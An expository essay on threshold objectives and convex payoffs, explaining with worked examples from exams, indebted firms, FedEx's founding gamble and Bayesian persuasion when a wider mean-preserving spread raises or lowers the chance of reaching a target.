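# Convex payoffs and why threshold objectives reward risk-seeking strategies

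## Payoffs, thresholds and spreads

A threshold objective is a goal that is met only if a result reaches a set level. Examples include passing an exam, winning a majority in an election and repaying a debt on time. Getting closer to the level without reaching it gains nothing, and this can reverse the usual advice about risk. People usually prefer a sure result to a gamble with the same average, often with good reason. They may have no such reason when the sure result falls short of the threshold, because missing by a lot is no worse than missing by a little. Economists use this reasoning to explain why the owners of indebted firms take large risks, and mathematicians use it to work out how a gambler should play for a target sum. Some pessimists about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) use it to argue for riskier research.

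Suppose a team needs 100 points for its project to succeed, and results cannot fall below a floor of 0. Its safe plan yields exactly 60, so it succeeds with probability 0. The team could instead stake its 60 points on a gamble that ends at 100 with probability 0.6 and at 0 with probability 0.4. The average result is still 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60, but the probability of success rises from 0 to 0.6, the highest possible with any fair gamble from 60.

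### Expected payoff

A payoff function assigns a value to each possible result. For the team, a result of 60 is worth 0 and a result of 100 is worth 1. The expected payoff of a plan is the average payoff of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the expected payoff calculation with a walker who must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Carrying it means staying dry but encumbered, which is worth 5 in any weather. Leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 10 in sunshine, so its expected payoff is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the walker should take the umbrella. The entry then changes the payoffs to 4 for dry and encumbered, 2 for wet, and 8 for dry and free, which keeps them in the same order. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected payoff of 4.4, compared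 with 4 for taking it, so the walker should leave it at home.

Whether to gamble therefore depends on how much better one result is than another, as well as on their order. Two people can agree that more points are never worse and still disagree about the team's gamble, because one values every point equally and the other values only crossing 100. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes which plan is best, so failure can be written as 0 and success as 1. The expected payoff is then the probability of success.

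The gamble's average result is 60 points, which is worth 0 to the team, but its expected payoff is 0.6. The only reason to gamble is that the expected payoff is higher than the payoff of the average result.

### Fair gambles, variance and spreads

A fair gamble is one whose average result equals what the gambler stakes. Staking 60 points on a 0.6 chance of 100 is fair. Staking them on a 0.5 chance of 100 is not, since the average result is 50 and the gambler gives up 10 points on average. (A team with no other route to 100 might accept that price.)

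Variance, the usual measure of how widely results scatter, is the average squared distance from the average result. The safe plan has a variance of 0. The team's gamble ends 40 points above its average with probability 0.6 and 60 points below it with probability 0.4, so its variance is 0.6 × 1,600 + 0.4 × 3,600 = 2,400.

A mean-preserving spread moves probability from the middle of a distribution towards both ends without changing the average. Replacing a certain 60 with an even chance of 50 or 70 is a small example. Rothschild and Stiglitz (1970), in *Increasing Risk*, used this idea to compare risk more precisely than variance does. They proved that one distribution is a mean-preserving spread of another exactly when it amounts to the other plus noise, and exactly when every risk-averse person would like it less. A distribution can have a greater variance than another without meeting either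 condition.

Suppose a gamble ends at 20 with probability 0.9 and at 420 with probability 0.1. Its average is again 60, and its variance is 14,400, six times that of the team's gamble. But its worst result is 20 rather than 0, so moving probability outwards in the team's gamble could not produce it. It also reaches 100 only one time in ten, so a threshold objective does not always reward higher variance.

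### Linear, step and kinked payoffs

Whether a spread helps depends on the shape of the payoff function. A function is convex if its curve lies on or below every straight line joining two of its points. For example, if a result is worth its square, 0 is worth 0 and 10 is worth 100. Halfway between those points, the line has a height of 50 and the curve has a height of 25. A function is concave if its curve lies on or above every such line. For example, if a result is worth its square root, 0 is worth 0 and 100 is worth 10. Halfway between those points, the line has a height of 5 and the curve has a height of about 7.1.

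The height of such a line at its midpoint is the expected payoff of an even gamble between its two ends, and the height of the curve there is the payoff of getting the average for certain. The gamble is therefore at least as good as the certain average if the payoff is convex, and no better if it is concave. Rothschild and Stiglitz define a risk averter as a person whose utility function (a payoff function for personal preference) is concave. The standard case is money, where each additional unit is worth less to a person than the one before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 example of a ticket that gives an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, and so returns 10,000 on average. It may be sensible for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for the ticket but not for a pauper, who feels the decline in the value of each further ducat more.

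A linear payoff is both convex and concave under these definitions, because its graph is a straight line. An hourly wage is an example. At £15 an hour, a worker with an even chance of getting 20 or 40 hours next week has expected pay of £450, the same as with a guaranteed 30 hours. Spreads therefore make no difference if pay is all that counts.

A step payoff is 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. The British theory test for car drivers has this form. According to the government's page *Pass mark and test result*, a candidate needs 43 of 50 points on the multiple-choice questions and 44 of 75 on hazard perception, and anyone who misses either mark must retake the whole test. On the questions, a score of 42 therefore has the same result as a score of 10, and a score of 50 has the same result as a score of 43.

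The step payoff is neither convex nor concave. Suppose the team's threshold is 100. A straight line from the result 0, worth 0, to the result 100, worth 1, has a height of 0.6 at 60. The payoff there is 0, which is below the line, so the payoff is not concave. A line from 60, worth 0, to 140, worth 1, has a height of 0.5 at 100. The payoff there is 1, which is above the line, so the payoff is not convex either. A team below the threshold can therefore gain from a spread that would lower the expected payoff of a team exactly at the threshold.

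A kinked payoff is also 0 up to the threshold, but above it the payoff rises in proportion to the excess, with no ceiling, so it is convex everywhere. A common example is a share in an indebted firm, whose owners receive whatever remains after the lenders are paid. Lecture slides from the University of Kentucky describe a firm with $8 million in assets and $10 million of debt due tomorrow. If the firm does nothing, the lenders take the $8 million and the shares are worth 0. If it bets the $8 million double or nothing in Las Vegas and wins, the lenders get their $10 million and the owners keep $6 million. If it loses, nobody gets anything. At fair odds the chance of winning is one half, so the bet raises the owners' expected payoff from 0 to $3 million and lowers the lenders' from $8 million to $5 million, while the combined expected payoff stays at $8 million.

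Shareholders in an indebted firm can gain from a riskier investment even when it does not raise the firm's expected payoff. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, considered an owner-manager choosing between two investments with the same cost and expected total payoff but different variances. The owner promises lenders the lower-variance investment, sells them bonds at a price that reflects the promise, and then switches to the higher-variance one. The firm's total value stays the same, but the shares gain as much value as the bonds lose. Jensen and Meckling derive this by treating the shares as a call option, which here is the right, without the obligation, to buy the firm back from its lenders for the face value of the debt. Such an option gains value as variance rises. They compare the owner's position to playing poker on borrowed money with very little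 of one's own at stake. Lenders who foresee the switch pay less for the bonds or refuse to lend, which Jensen and Meckling argue is one reason large firms are not financed almost entirely by debt.

A conclusion about the step may not hold for the kink, or the reverse, even though the two look alike from below the threshold. Four plans for the team show why. All four average 60, and each is a mean-preserving spread of the one above it.

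| Plan | Variance | Expected linear payoff | Expected step payoff | Expected kinked payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 for certain | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 or 70, even chances | 100 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 2,400 | 60 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 300 with probability 0.2, otherwise 0 | 14,400 | 60 | 0.2 | 40 |

The small spread doesn't help the team, because 70 is still short of 100. The gamble on exactly 100 is the best of the four under a step payoff but worthless under a kinked payoff, because a result of 100 doesn't exceed the threshold. The long shot at 300 is the best plan for a shareholder, but a team that only needs to pass gains nothing from the extra 200 points, and aiming for them lowers its chance of passing.

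### The argument and its assumptions

The simplest argument for gambling assumes that only results at or above the threshold have any worth and that the safe plan is certain to fall short. The safe plan's expected payoff is then 0. A gamble that might reach the threshold has an expected payoff above 0, and if it fails the team is no worse off than under the safe plan, so the team should gamble. This holds even if the gamble is unfair, since a 1% chance of reaching the threshold is better than none. However, the argument requires that the safe plan have no chance of success. If the safe plan had a 0.7 chance of reaching 100, swapping it for the 0.6 gamble would be a mistake.

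Frederick Smith, the founder of FedEx, reportedly reasoned this way. An obituary in The American Bazaar (2025) quotes the memoir of Roger Frock, the company's first general manager. In the company's early days, after an attempt to raise money had failed, Smith flew to Las Vegas with its last $5,000 and won $27,000. Frock asked how he could have done it. "What difference does it make?" Smith replied, and pointed out that without money for fuel the planes could not have flown anyway. A fair all-or-nothing bet that turns $5,000 into $27,000 succeeds with probability 5/27, or a little under one in five, and casinos offer worse than fair odds. The story rests on Frock's recollection, and people retell it because the bet succeeded, so it illustrates the reasoning but is not evidence of how often such bets succeed.

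The argument makes five assumptions, and the following sections test each of them in turn.

- A fixed budget. The team has 60 points and no way to earn or borrow more. If a backer would add 40, the safe plan would reach 100 and the case for gambling would vanish.
- One decisive outcome. The result counts once, and nothing comes after it. Smith's winnings kept FedEx going for only another week, after which it needed money again. A learner driver who fails the theory test can sit it again after three working days.
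- Independent bets. The success or failure of one bet does not alter the chances of another. This has no bearing on a single gamble, but it matters once the team divides its budget. Suppose it backs two projects, each with a 0.5 chance and either one sufficient. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.25; if they always fail together, with probability 0.5.
- A known threshold. The team knows that it needs 100. If the true requirement might be 55, the safe plan might succeed after all, and the gamble would put that chance at risk.
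- Failures that all cost the same. Ending at 0 is no worse than ending at 60. For the owners of the indebted firm this holds exactly, since their shares are worth nothing in either case. For the lenders, one failure returns $8 million and the other returns nothing. Smith's wager had people in the lenders' position too: Business Insider's *The Founder Of FedEx Saved The Company From Bankruptcy* mentions pilots who had put company costs on their own credit cards and paychecks that had gone uncashed. A lost $5,000 would have made no difference to whether the planes flew on Monday, but it might have made some to them.

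## How to test whether a wider spread helps

If a plan is certain to fall short of the threshold, taking more risk can't lower its chance of success, which is already 0. Most plans have some chance of success, and a wider spread may raise or lower it. The effect depends on the shape of the payoff function over the range of possible results. If the function is convex over that range, a wider spread around the same mean never lowers the expected payoff.

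### Jensen's inequality

Write g for a payoff function, X for the uncertain result of a plan, and E for an average weighted by probability. Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906, holds for every convex g as long as both averages are finite:

E[g(X)] ≥ g(E[X])

The left side is the plan's expected payoff, and the right side is the payoff of getting the plan's average result for certain. The left side is at most the right side when g is concave, and the two are equal when g is linear.

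For a plan with two possible results, the inequality is the definition of convexity. *Jensen's Inequality*, a page of an online probability course, extends it to any finite number of results by induction. For example, suppose a plan gives 0, 60 or 120, each with probability 1/3, and a result is worth its square. The expected payoff is 6,000. Merging the 60 and the 120 into their average, 90, lowers the expected payoff to 5,400, because their squares average 9,000 but the square of 90 is only 8,100. Merging the 0 and the 90, which now has probability 2/3, into their weighted average, 60, lowers it again to 3,600. With a convex payoff, no such merger can raise the expected payoff, and enough mergers turn any plan into one that gives its average for certain.

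The gap between 6,000 and 3,600 is 2,400, which is the plan's variance. The gap always equals the variance when the payoff is the square of the result, so variance measures what a plan gains under that payoff. Other convex payoffs may rank plans differently.

A smooth payoff function is convex exactly when its second derivative is never negative. For example, x² is convex because its second derivative is 2. The kinked payoff has no derivative at its threshold, but a continuous function is also convex if its slope never falls as the result rises. The kinked payoff meets this condition because its slope is 0 below the threshold and a positive constant above it.

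### Spreading a plan that is already uncertain

Jensen's inequality compares a gamble with a guaranteed result, but people more often have to choose between two gambles. A mean-preserving spread can be thought of as a second, fair gamble that follows a particular result of the first. Suppose a plan ends at 50 or 110 with equal chances. If 110 comes up, the team tosses a coin and ends at 90 or 130 instead. The average result stays at 80, because 90 and 130 average 110. Rasmusen and Petrakis (1992), in *Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread*, credit David Hirshleifer with this way of looking at a spread.

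Call the change that the follow-up gamble makes Z. Its average is 0 whatever the first result was. At each first result x, Jensen's inequality therefore gives E[g(x + Z)] ≥ g(x) for a convex g. Averaging over all the possible values of x gives

E[g(X + Z)] ≥ E[g(X)].

So every mean-preserving spread either raises the expected value of a convex payoff or leaves it unchanged.

A wider spread often leaves the expected value of a kinked payoff unchanged. In *When Does Extra Risk Strictly Increase an Option's Value?*, Rasmusen (2007) considers a call option on an asset now worth $40. The holder may buy the asset for $50, so the payoff is kinked at $50. If some probability moves from the range between $38 and $42 out to the ranges $10 to $15 and $45 to $49, the asset becomes riskier but the option gains no value, because the chances of every price above $50 don't change. A spread raises the expected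 kinked payoff only if it reaches across the threshold. For example, with a threshold of 100, replacing a 0.5 chance of 110 with a 0.5 chance of a coin toss between 90 and 130 raises the expected kinked payoff from 0.5 × 10 = 5 to 0.25 × 30 = 7.5.

### Three definitions of "riskier" that agree

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that three conditions on a change in a distribution are equivalent: it adds noise, every risk-averter dislikes it, and it moves weight into the tails, as mean-preserving spreads do. They show that each condition implies the next and that the last implies the first. Noise implies dislike by the argument just given, with the inequality reversed because a risk-averter's payoff function is concave. To get from dislike to tail weight, they consider, for each level y, a risk-averter who minds shortfalls below y in proportion to their size and is indifferent among outcomes above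 y. If every risk-averter dislikes the change, so do these, so the expected shortfall below every level must be at least as large after the change as before. To get from tail weight back to noise, they build the change out of single spreads, each of which amounts to a follow-up gamble.

The condition on shortfalls also gives a test that one can do by hand. Côté and Wang (2025), in *On convex order and supermodular order without finite mean*, state it in terms of kinked payoffs. If the averages are finite, Y is at least as spread out as X exactly when the two averages are equal and E[max(Y − w, 0)] ≥ E[max(X − w, 0)] for every threshold w. Abe (2024) points out in *On Rothschild-Stiglitz's Characterization of Increasing Risk* that if the plans have finitely many possible results, it is enough to set w equal to each result that either plan can produce.

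Here is the test for three plans that all average 60. The figures are expected kinked payoffs.

| Threshold | 60 for certain | 100 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0 | 420 with probability 0.1, otherwise 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 20 | 40 | 48 | 40 |
| 60 | 0 | 24 | 36 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| 420 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both gambles are spreads of the certain 60, since neither has a lower figure than the certain result in any row. But neither gamble is a spread of the other, because the gamble on 100 has the higher figure at a threshold of 20 and the gamble on 420 has the higher figure at 60 and 100. Rothschild and Stiglitz emphasise that their ordering is only partial, and that when it fails to rank two plans with the same average, some risk-averse people would prefer one and some the other. For someone who values every point up to 20 equally and points beyond that not at all,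 the gamble on 420 is worth 20 and the gamble on 100 only 12. If that limit is 100 instead, the gamble on 100 is worth 60 and the gamble on 420 is worth 28.

Lemma 1, the part of Rothschild and Stiglitz's proof that builds a change out of single spreads, contained an error. They had defined a single spread as one that moves probability from two points in the middle to two points further out. Rasmusen and Petrakis found that the proof used a strict inequality where only a weak one holds. Rothschild agreed in a letter that "there is a glitch in our proof", and Rasmusen (2019) reproduces the letter in *The Story of "Defining the Mean-Preserving Spread"*. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) also corrected the lemma in *A Comment on Rothschild and Stiglitz's "Increasing Risk"* and reported that all of the original conclusions still hold.

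The definition of a spread needed changing. Abe reports that Rajat Deb and Tae Kun Seo showed in 2011 that the lemma is false in general for four-point spreads but true for three-point spreads, which move probability from one point to both sides of it. For example, no series of four-point spreads can start from a guaranteed 60, because a four-point spread must take probability from two different points and a guaranteed result has only one. The agreement between noise, dislike and tail weight still holds, because it does not depend on the four-point definition.

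The convex-payoff test depends on finite averages. Rothschild and Stiglitz considered only results within a bounded interval. Côté and Wang show that interpreting the test as a comparison of spread can fail outside one, using the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve whose tails are so heavy that it has no average. Doubling every result spreads the distribution out, but the original and doubled versions each pass the test against the other, because every convex payoff that isn't constant has an infinite or undefined expected value under both. Models with infinite averages occur in finance and insurance, so it is worth checking that the average is finite before applying the test to heavy-tailed results.

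### The same spread under a step and under a kink

The coin toss that raised the kinked payoff from 5 to 7.5 lowers the probability of reaching 100 from 0.5 to 0.25. Without the toss, the plan ends at 110 half the time and passes. With it, half of those cases end at 90 instead. A shareholder in an indebted firm would therefore want the toss, but an exam candidate who needs 100 to pass should refuse it.

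A different spread might help the same candidate. Suppose the team keeps the 110 but replaces the 50 with a coin toss between 0 and 100. The probability of success rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the expected kinked payoff stays at 5, since a result of exactly 100 has no excess. Whether a mean-preserving spread helps with a step payoff therefore depends on which results it acts on.

Suppose a single spread takes probability q away from a result m and moves it to a lower result l and a higher result h. To keep the average unchanged, a share (m − l)/(h − l) of q must go to h and a share (h − m)/(h − l) must go to l. The effect on the chance of reaching the threshold T depends on where T lies relative to l, m and h.

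| Position of the threshold T | Probability of success | Expected kinked payoff |
|---|---|---|
| At or below l | unchanged | unchanged |
| Above l and at or below m | falls by q(h − m)/(h − l) | rises by q(T − l)(h − m)/(h − l) |
| Above m and below h | rises by q(m − l)/(h − l) | rises by q(h − T)(m − l)/(h − l) |
| Exactly h | rises by q(m − l)/(h − l) | unchanged |
| Above h | unchanged | unchanged |

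For the toss between 90 and 130, q is 0.5, m is 110 and T is 100. The probability of success falls by 0.5 × 20/40 = 0.25, and the kinked payoff rises by 0.5 × 10 × 20/40 = 2.5.

No spread can lower the expected kinked payoff. A spread lowers the probability of success only when it moves some probability from a passing result to below the threshold. It can't lower that probability if every possible result falls short, and it can't raise it if every possible result already passes.

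A harmful spread must move some probability above the threshold T, because it starts from a result at or above T and goes up as well as down. A wider spread therefore cannot hurt a team whose results cannot exceed T. For example, if a test is scored from 0 to 100 and the pass mark is 100, every spread either helps or makes no difference. The step payoff is convex over that range because it is 0 everywhere except at 100, where it is 1, and a straight line from any failing result to the 1 at 100 lies above it. The step stops being convex only when results above 100 are possible.

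Replacing the step with a steep ramp can make the effect easier to see. The payoff is then 0 up to 99, rises steadily to 1 at 100, and stays at 1 above that. (An uncertain threshold produces a similar but gentler slope.) The slope goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, so the ramp bends upwards at the bottom and flattens at the top. The ramp equals the kinked payoff with a threshold of 99 minus the kinked payoff with a threshold of 100. A spread never lowers the expected value of either kinked payoff, but the ramp gains only if the one at 99 rises by more. With the toss between 90 and 130, the expected kinked payoff at 99 rises from 5.5 to 7.75 and the one at 100 rises from 5 to 7.5, so the expected value of the ramp falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

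Rothschild and Stiglitz note that for every differentiable payoff that is neither convex nor concave, some spread raises the expected value and some further spread lowers it. A step payoff isn't differentiable at the threshold, but it behaves the same way, as the team's gambles on 100 and on 300 showed.

A mean-preserving spread can move nearly all of the probability to the average. For example, one distribution gives an even chance of 198 or 202, and another gives a 98% chance of exactly 200, a 1% chance of 100 and a 1% chance of 300. The second is a mean-preserving spread of the first, and no risk-averse person prefers it. It also lowers the chance of reaching 201 from 0.5 to 0.01.

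### Why variance is the wrong test

A plan can have a higher variance than the alternative without being a spread of it, and then even a convex payoff can have a lower expected value. Rasmusen gives an example in which a person's wealth is 7 with probability 0.8 and 12 with probability 0.2, for an average of 8 and a variance of 4. The alternative is 10 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, which has the same average but a variance of 16. An option to buy at 11 has an expected payoff of 0.2 in the first case and 0 in the second. A risk-averse person who values each unit above 10 half as much as each unit below it prefers the second, by 8 to 7.8. Both results are the opposite of what one would expect from a higher variance. Rothschild and Stiglitz show that ranking plans with equal averages by variance agrees with ranking them by expected payoff only when the payoff function is quadratic.

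Even when greater variance comes from a genuine spread, it can reduce the chance of success, as it did in the gamble on 300. A more extreme example is a gamble with a 10% chance of 600 and a 90% chance of 0. It averages 60 and passes the kinked-payoff test for being a spread of the gamble on 100. Its variance is 32,400, but a team that needs 100 succeeds with probability 0.1 instead of 0.6.

A gamble that pays either h or nothing, and averages 60, has a variance of 60(h − 60) and pays off with probability 60/h. Once h is past 100, increasing the variance further makes success less likely.

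Finance textbooks sometimes confuse step payoffs with kinked ones. Rasmusen quotes a textbook by Copeland and Weston, which says option holders gain from variance because it increases "the probability that the stock price will exceed the exercise price". That probability is the expected value of a step payoff, but an option's payoff is kinked. An option can become more valuable while the chance of using it falls, as the comparison between 100 and 600 shows for any exercise price a little below 100.

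Moving every result away from the average by the same factor increases the variance and can raise, but never lower, the chance of reaching a threshold above the average. Doubling the distances, for example, moves a result 10 below the average to 20 below and a result 30 above it to 60 above. If the threshold is below the average, the chance can only fall or stay the same. For a normal distribution (the symmetric bell curve) with an average of 60, the chance of reaching 100 is about 0.02 when the standard deviation, the square root of the variance, is 20. It rises to about 0.16 when the standard deviation is 40 and 0.31 when it is 80. Rothschild and Stiglitz discuss the economist James Tobin's conjecture that analysis by average and variance works for restricted families of distributions, and they find his proof valid only for families whose members differ by a shift and a uniform stretch.

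However, stretching results evenly around the average requires room below it, which a floor limits. At a standard deviation of 80, more than a fifth of the normally distributed results above would be below 0. When results cannot go below 0, a wider spread has to lengthen the upper tail. The lognormal distribution, a common model of share prices, has this property. The table keeps its average at 60 and widens it in each row, so each row is a mean-preserving spread of the one before.

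| Standard deviation of the logarithm | Chance of reaching 100 | Expected kinked payoff above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 36 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 50 |

As the spread widens, the kinked payoff keeps growing, but the chance of success peaks at about 0.16 and then falls back towards 0. With very wide spreads, nearly all of the probability lies close to the floor, and the average stays at 60 only because of a few enormous results. So if a team starts well below its threshold and its results have a floor, extra variance raises its chance of success at first but eventually lowers it.

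### Risk aversion with only two outcomes

With a true step payoff, a cautious team should take as much risk as a bold one. Everyone who prefers success to failure can score failure as 0 and success as 1, so they all rank plans by their probability of success. Risk aversion affects how highly a person values a middling result compared with the two extremes, and here there is no middling result. Somebody who would refuse an even bet of £1,000 should still take a 0.6 chance of success over none.

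If success and failure are the only two outcomes, risk is no reason to reject a plan that raises the probability of success. An objector must dispute the probabilities or argue that there are more than two outcomes, perhaps because a near miss has some value or some failures are worse than others.

Economists have tried to induce risk neutrality in the laboratory by paying subjects in tickets, each of which adds the same amount to the chance of winning one fixed prize. A person who maximises expected payoff, and who correctly multiplies the probabilities when one chance depends on another, should then care only about the average number of tickets and not about how widely the number varies. In *Inducing Risk Neutral Preferences with Binary Lotteries*, subjects who were generally risk-averse about money moved significantly towards risk neutrality when they played for tickets. But Kirchkamp,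 Oechssler and Sofianos (2021), in *The Binary Lottery Procedure does not induce risk neutrality*, found that the method failed to produce risk neutrality in two standard tasks for measuring attitudes to risk. A person guided by expected payoff should still choose by the probability of success, but that rule does not reliably predict what people will choose.

### A test procedure

Anyone who knows the full distributions of two plans can calculate both expected payoffs and pick the plan with the higher one. The steps below are mainly useful to someone who knows less, for example only that one plan is noisier than the other.

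1. Compare the averages. If the wider plan has a different average, it is not a mean-preserving spread, and one has to calculate the expected payoffs directly.
2. Check that the wider plan really is a spread. Either identify the fair follow-up gamble that it adds, or compare the expected kinked payoffs at every result that either plan can produce. A greater variance is not enough.
3. Draw the payoff function between the lowest and the highest result that either plan can produce, and ignore the rest. If it is convex over that range, the wider plan is at least as good. If it is concave, the wider plan is no better.
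4. If the range contains a step with room above it, work out which results change sides. Add up the probability that moves from failing results to passing ones, and subtract the probability that moves the other way.

The fourth step requires knowledge that people often lack. If nobody can say which results a wider spread would change, a plan's extra noise is no reason to prefer it for a threshold objective, unless the safer plan has almost no chance of success. Switching can lower a team's chance of success by at most two percentage points if its current plan succeeds 2% of the time, but by as much as 50 if the plan succeeds half the time.

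## How to find the best gamble and what it is worth

The test procedure compares proposed plans. A team that can design its own gamble also needs to know the highest chance of success any gamble could give it. If wider spreads come with lower averages, the team needs to know how much of the average to give up for a wider spread.

### The highest possible chance of success

Suppose that results cannot fall below 0 and that the threshold t is positive. Let S be 1 if the result X reaches t, and 0 if it doesn't. Then

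t × S ≤ X, and therefore

t × P(X ≥ t) ≤ E[X].

The first line holds for every result because the left side is t when X is at least t and 0 otherwise, and X is never negative. Averaging both sides gives the second line. Dividing by t gives Markov's inequality: the chance of reaching t is at most the average result divided by t. With an average of 60 and a threshold of 100, that chance is at most 0.6. The team's gamble on exactly 100 succeeds with probability 0.6, so no plan with an average of 60 or less can beat it.

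A plan attains the ceiling only if the first line is an equality for every result that can occur, which means that every result is either 0 or t. Any other plan wastes points in one of two ways. It may leave the team with some points after a failure, or with more than t after a success. Averaging each kind of waste over all outcomes, successes and failures alike, gives an exact account:

chance of success = (average result − average left after failure − average excess over t) / t.

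The gamble on 300 ends at 0 when it fails, so it wastes no points in failures, but its average excess is 0.2 × 200 = 40 points. Its chance of success is therefore (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2. The gamble that ends at 20 or 420 wastes 18 points in failures and 32 in excess, so its chance is 0.1. The lognormal plan whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 1 wastes about 30 points in failures and 14 in excess, which is about three quarters of its average.

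If the floor is some other number L, the ceiling becomes (average − L)/(t − L). A floor of 20 lowers the team's ceiling to 40/80 = 0.5, because the team can no longer stake its last 20 points. With no floor, there is no ceiling. A gamble that ends at 100 with probability 0.99 and at −3,900 with probability 0.01 also averages 60. A team can take such a gamble only if it can lose more than it has, for example by playing with borrowed money.

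### The concave envelope

Markov's inequality covers the step payoff. The concave envelope gives the best expected payoff for other shapes too. It is the lowest concave curve on or above the payoff function. For a step at t and a floor of 0, the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at the floor to 1 at t, then stays at 1. If t is 100, the envelope's height at 60 is 0.6.

Write g for the payoff function and V for its envelope. For any gamble,

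E[g(X)] ≤ E[V(X)] ≤ V(E[X]).

The first inequality holds because V is never below g, and the second is Jensen's inequality for a concave function. So no gamble with an average of 60 can be worth more than the height of V at 60. Where V is above g, it is normally a straight line between two points where the curves touch, and a fair gamble between those two results is worth exactly the height of the line. For the step, the curves touch at 0 and t, the same two results found using Markov's inequality.

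*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses an envelope of this kind to find the best investigation for a prosecutor. A judge starts with a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty, and convicts if the evidence raises it to 0.5 or more. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty, chooses the investigation, and must report its findings honestly. The judge's probability corresponds to the team's points. Evidence can move it up or down, but a judge who updates correctly expects no change on average, so every investigation is a fair gamble. The envelope's height at 0.3 is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. To reach it, the prosecutor picks an investigation that always incriminates a guilty defendant and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. With probability 0.6 the judge then ends at exactly 0.5 and convicts, and with probability 0.4 the judge ends at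 0.

An investigation that always revealed whether the defendant was guilty would produce half as many convictions. It would raise the judge's probability of guilt to 1 for the 30% of defendants who are guilty, which is twice the probability a conviction requires, and lower it to 0 for the rest. The team overshoots in the same way if it aims for 120 instead of 100, which lowers its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.5.

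A shareholder with a kinked payoff does best by aiming as high as possible. If no result can exceed 300, the envelope of the payoff kinked at 100 is a straight line from 0 at the floor to 200 at 300. Its height at 60 is 40, which is the value of the long shot that ends at 300 or 0. If results have no upper limit, a fair gamble from 60 that ends at h or 0 is worth 60 − 6,000/h. There is then no best gamble, because this value keeps rising towards 60 as h grows without reaching it.

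The envelope also gives the value of holding any number of points before gambling. For a team with a step payoff that can take any fair gamble, holding x points below the threshold t gives a chance of success of x/t. If t is 100, ten more points add 0.1 to that chance whether the team has 20 points or 80. A preliminary toss that turns 60 points into 50 or 70 leaves the chance at 0.6, the average of 0.5 and 0.7. The team is therefore risk-neutral about fair gambles that can't take it past the threshold, even though its payoff below the threshold is flat. A fair gamble that can overshoot the threshold lowers its chance of success. For example, a preliminary gamble that turns 60 points into 20 with probability 0.9 or 420 with probability 0.1 cuts the chance from 0.6 to 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28.

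A team in this position should never accept a lower average in return for a wider spread. A plan that averages 55 gives it at most a 0.55 chance, compared with the 0.6 it already has. Accepting a lower average can make sense only for a team that cannot find the fair gamble it wants.

### The price of spread

Most teams choose from a short list of plans, and the riskier ones often have lower average scores. If the safe plan is certain to fall short of the target, any plan with a chance of reaching it is better, however low its average. For example, if a team needs 100 points and its safe plan averages 60, it should prefer a plan with a 1% chance of scoring 100, even if that plan averages only 1 point.

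If the safe plan has some chance of success, a gamble can give up only so much average payoff and still match that chance. By Markov's inequality, a plan that reaches the threshold t with probability p must average at least p × t. If the threshold is 100, a gamble needs an average of at least 50 to match a plan that succeeds half the time, but only 2 to match one that succeeds 2% of the time.

For normally distributed results, the chance of success depends on a single number,

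z = (average − t) / standard deviation,

which measures how many standard deviations the average lies above the threshold. It is negative if the average falls short. A higher z always means a higher chance. Here are three plans for reaching 100.

| Average | Standard deviation | z | Chance of reaching 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 20 | −2 | 2.3% |
| 70 | 20 | −1.5 | 6.7% |
| 50 | 40 | −1.25 | 10.6% |

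The plan with the lowest average has the best chance of reaching the threshold. Compared with the plan that averages 60, its average is 10 points lower and its standard deviation is 20 points higher, and its chance is more than four times as high.

The rate of exchange follows from the definition of z. Rearranging it gives average = t + z × standard deviation. All plans with the same z therefore have the same chance, and on a graph of average against standard deviation they lie on a straight line with slope z. Below the threshold z is negative, so raising the standard deviation by one unit allows the average to fall by

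(t − average) / standard deviation

units without changing the chance of success. For the plan with average 60 and standard deviation 20, the rate is 40/20 = 2. Doubling its standard deviation to 40 is therefore worth up to 40 points of average, and the team would gain from the switch as long as the new average stayed above 20.

Behavioural ecologists use the same rule. *On the Origin of Risk Sensitivity* (Lim, Wittek and Parkinson, 2015) reviews a model of a small bird in winter that survives the night only if its energy reserve at dusk exceeds a fixed requirement. Given two food sources with the same average, the bird should choose the steady one if its expected reserve is above the requirement and the variable one if it is below. The paper gives the exchange rate per unit of variance as (t − average)/(2 × variance), which is 0.05 for a plan with average 60 and standard deviation 20. Near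 a standard deviation of 20, each extra point adds about 40 units of variance, so this agrees with the rate of 2 per point of standard deviation.

A wider spread can add little probability even when the exchange rate is high. With a standard deviation of 20, the rate is 2 at an average of 60 and 4 at an average of 20. But at an average of 20, the chance of reaching 100 is about 3 in 100,000, and a small increase in the average or the standard deviation leaves it close to 0. The rate is high there because raising the average adds even less probability than widening the spread. For a given standard deviation, a small increase in it adds the most probability when the average is one standard deviation below the threshold. With a standard deviation of 20, the gain is about 1.2 percentage points per unit at an average of 80, compared with 0.5 at an average of 60.

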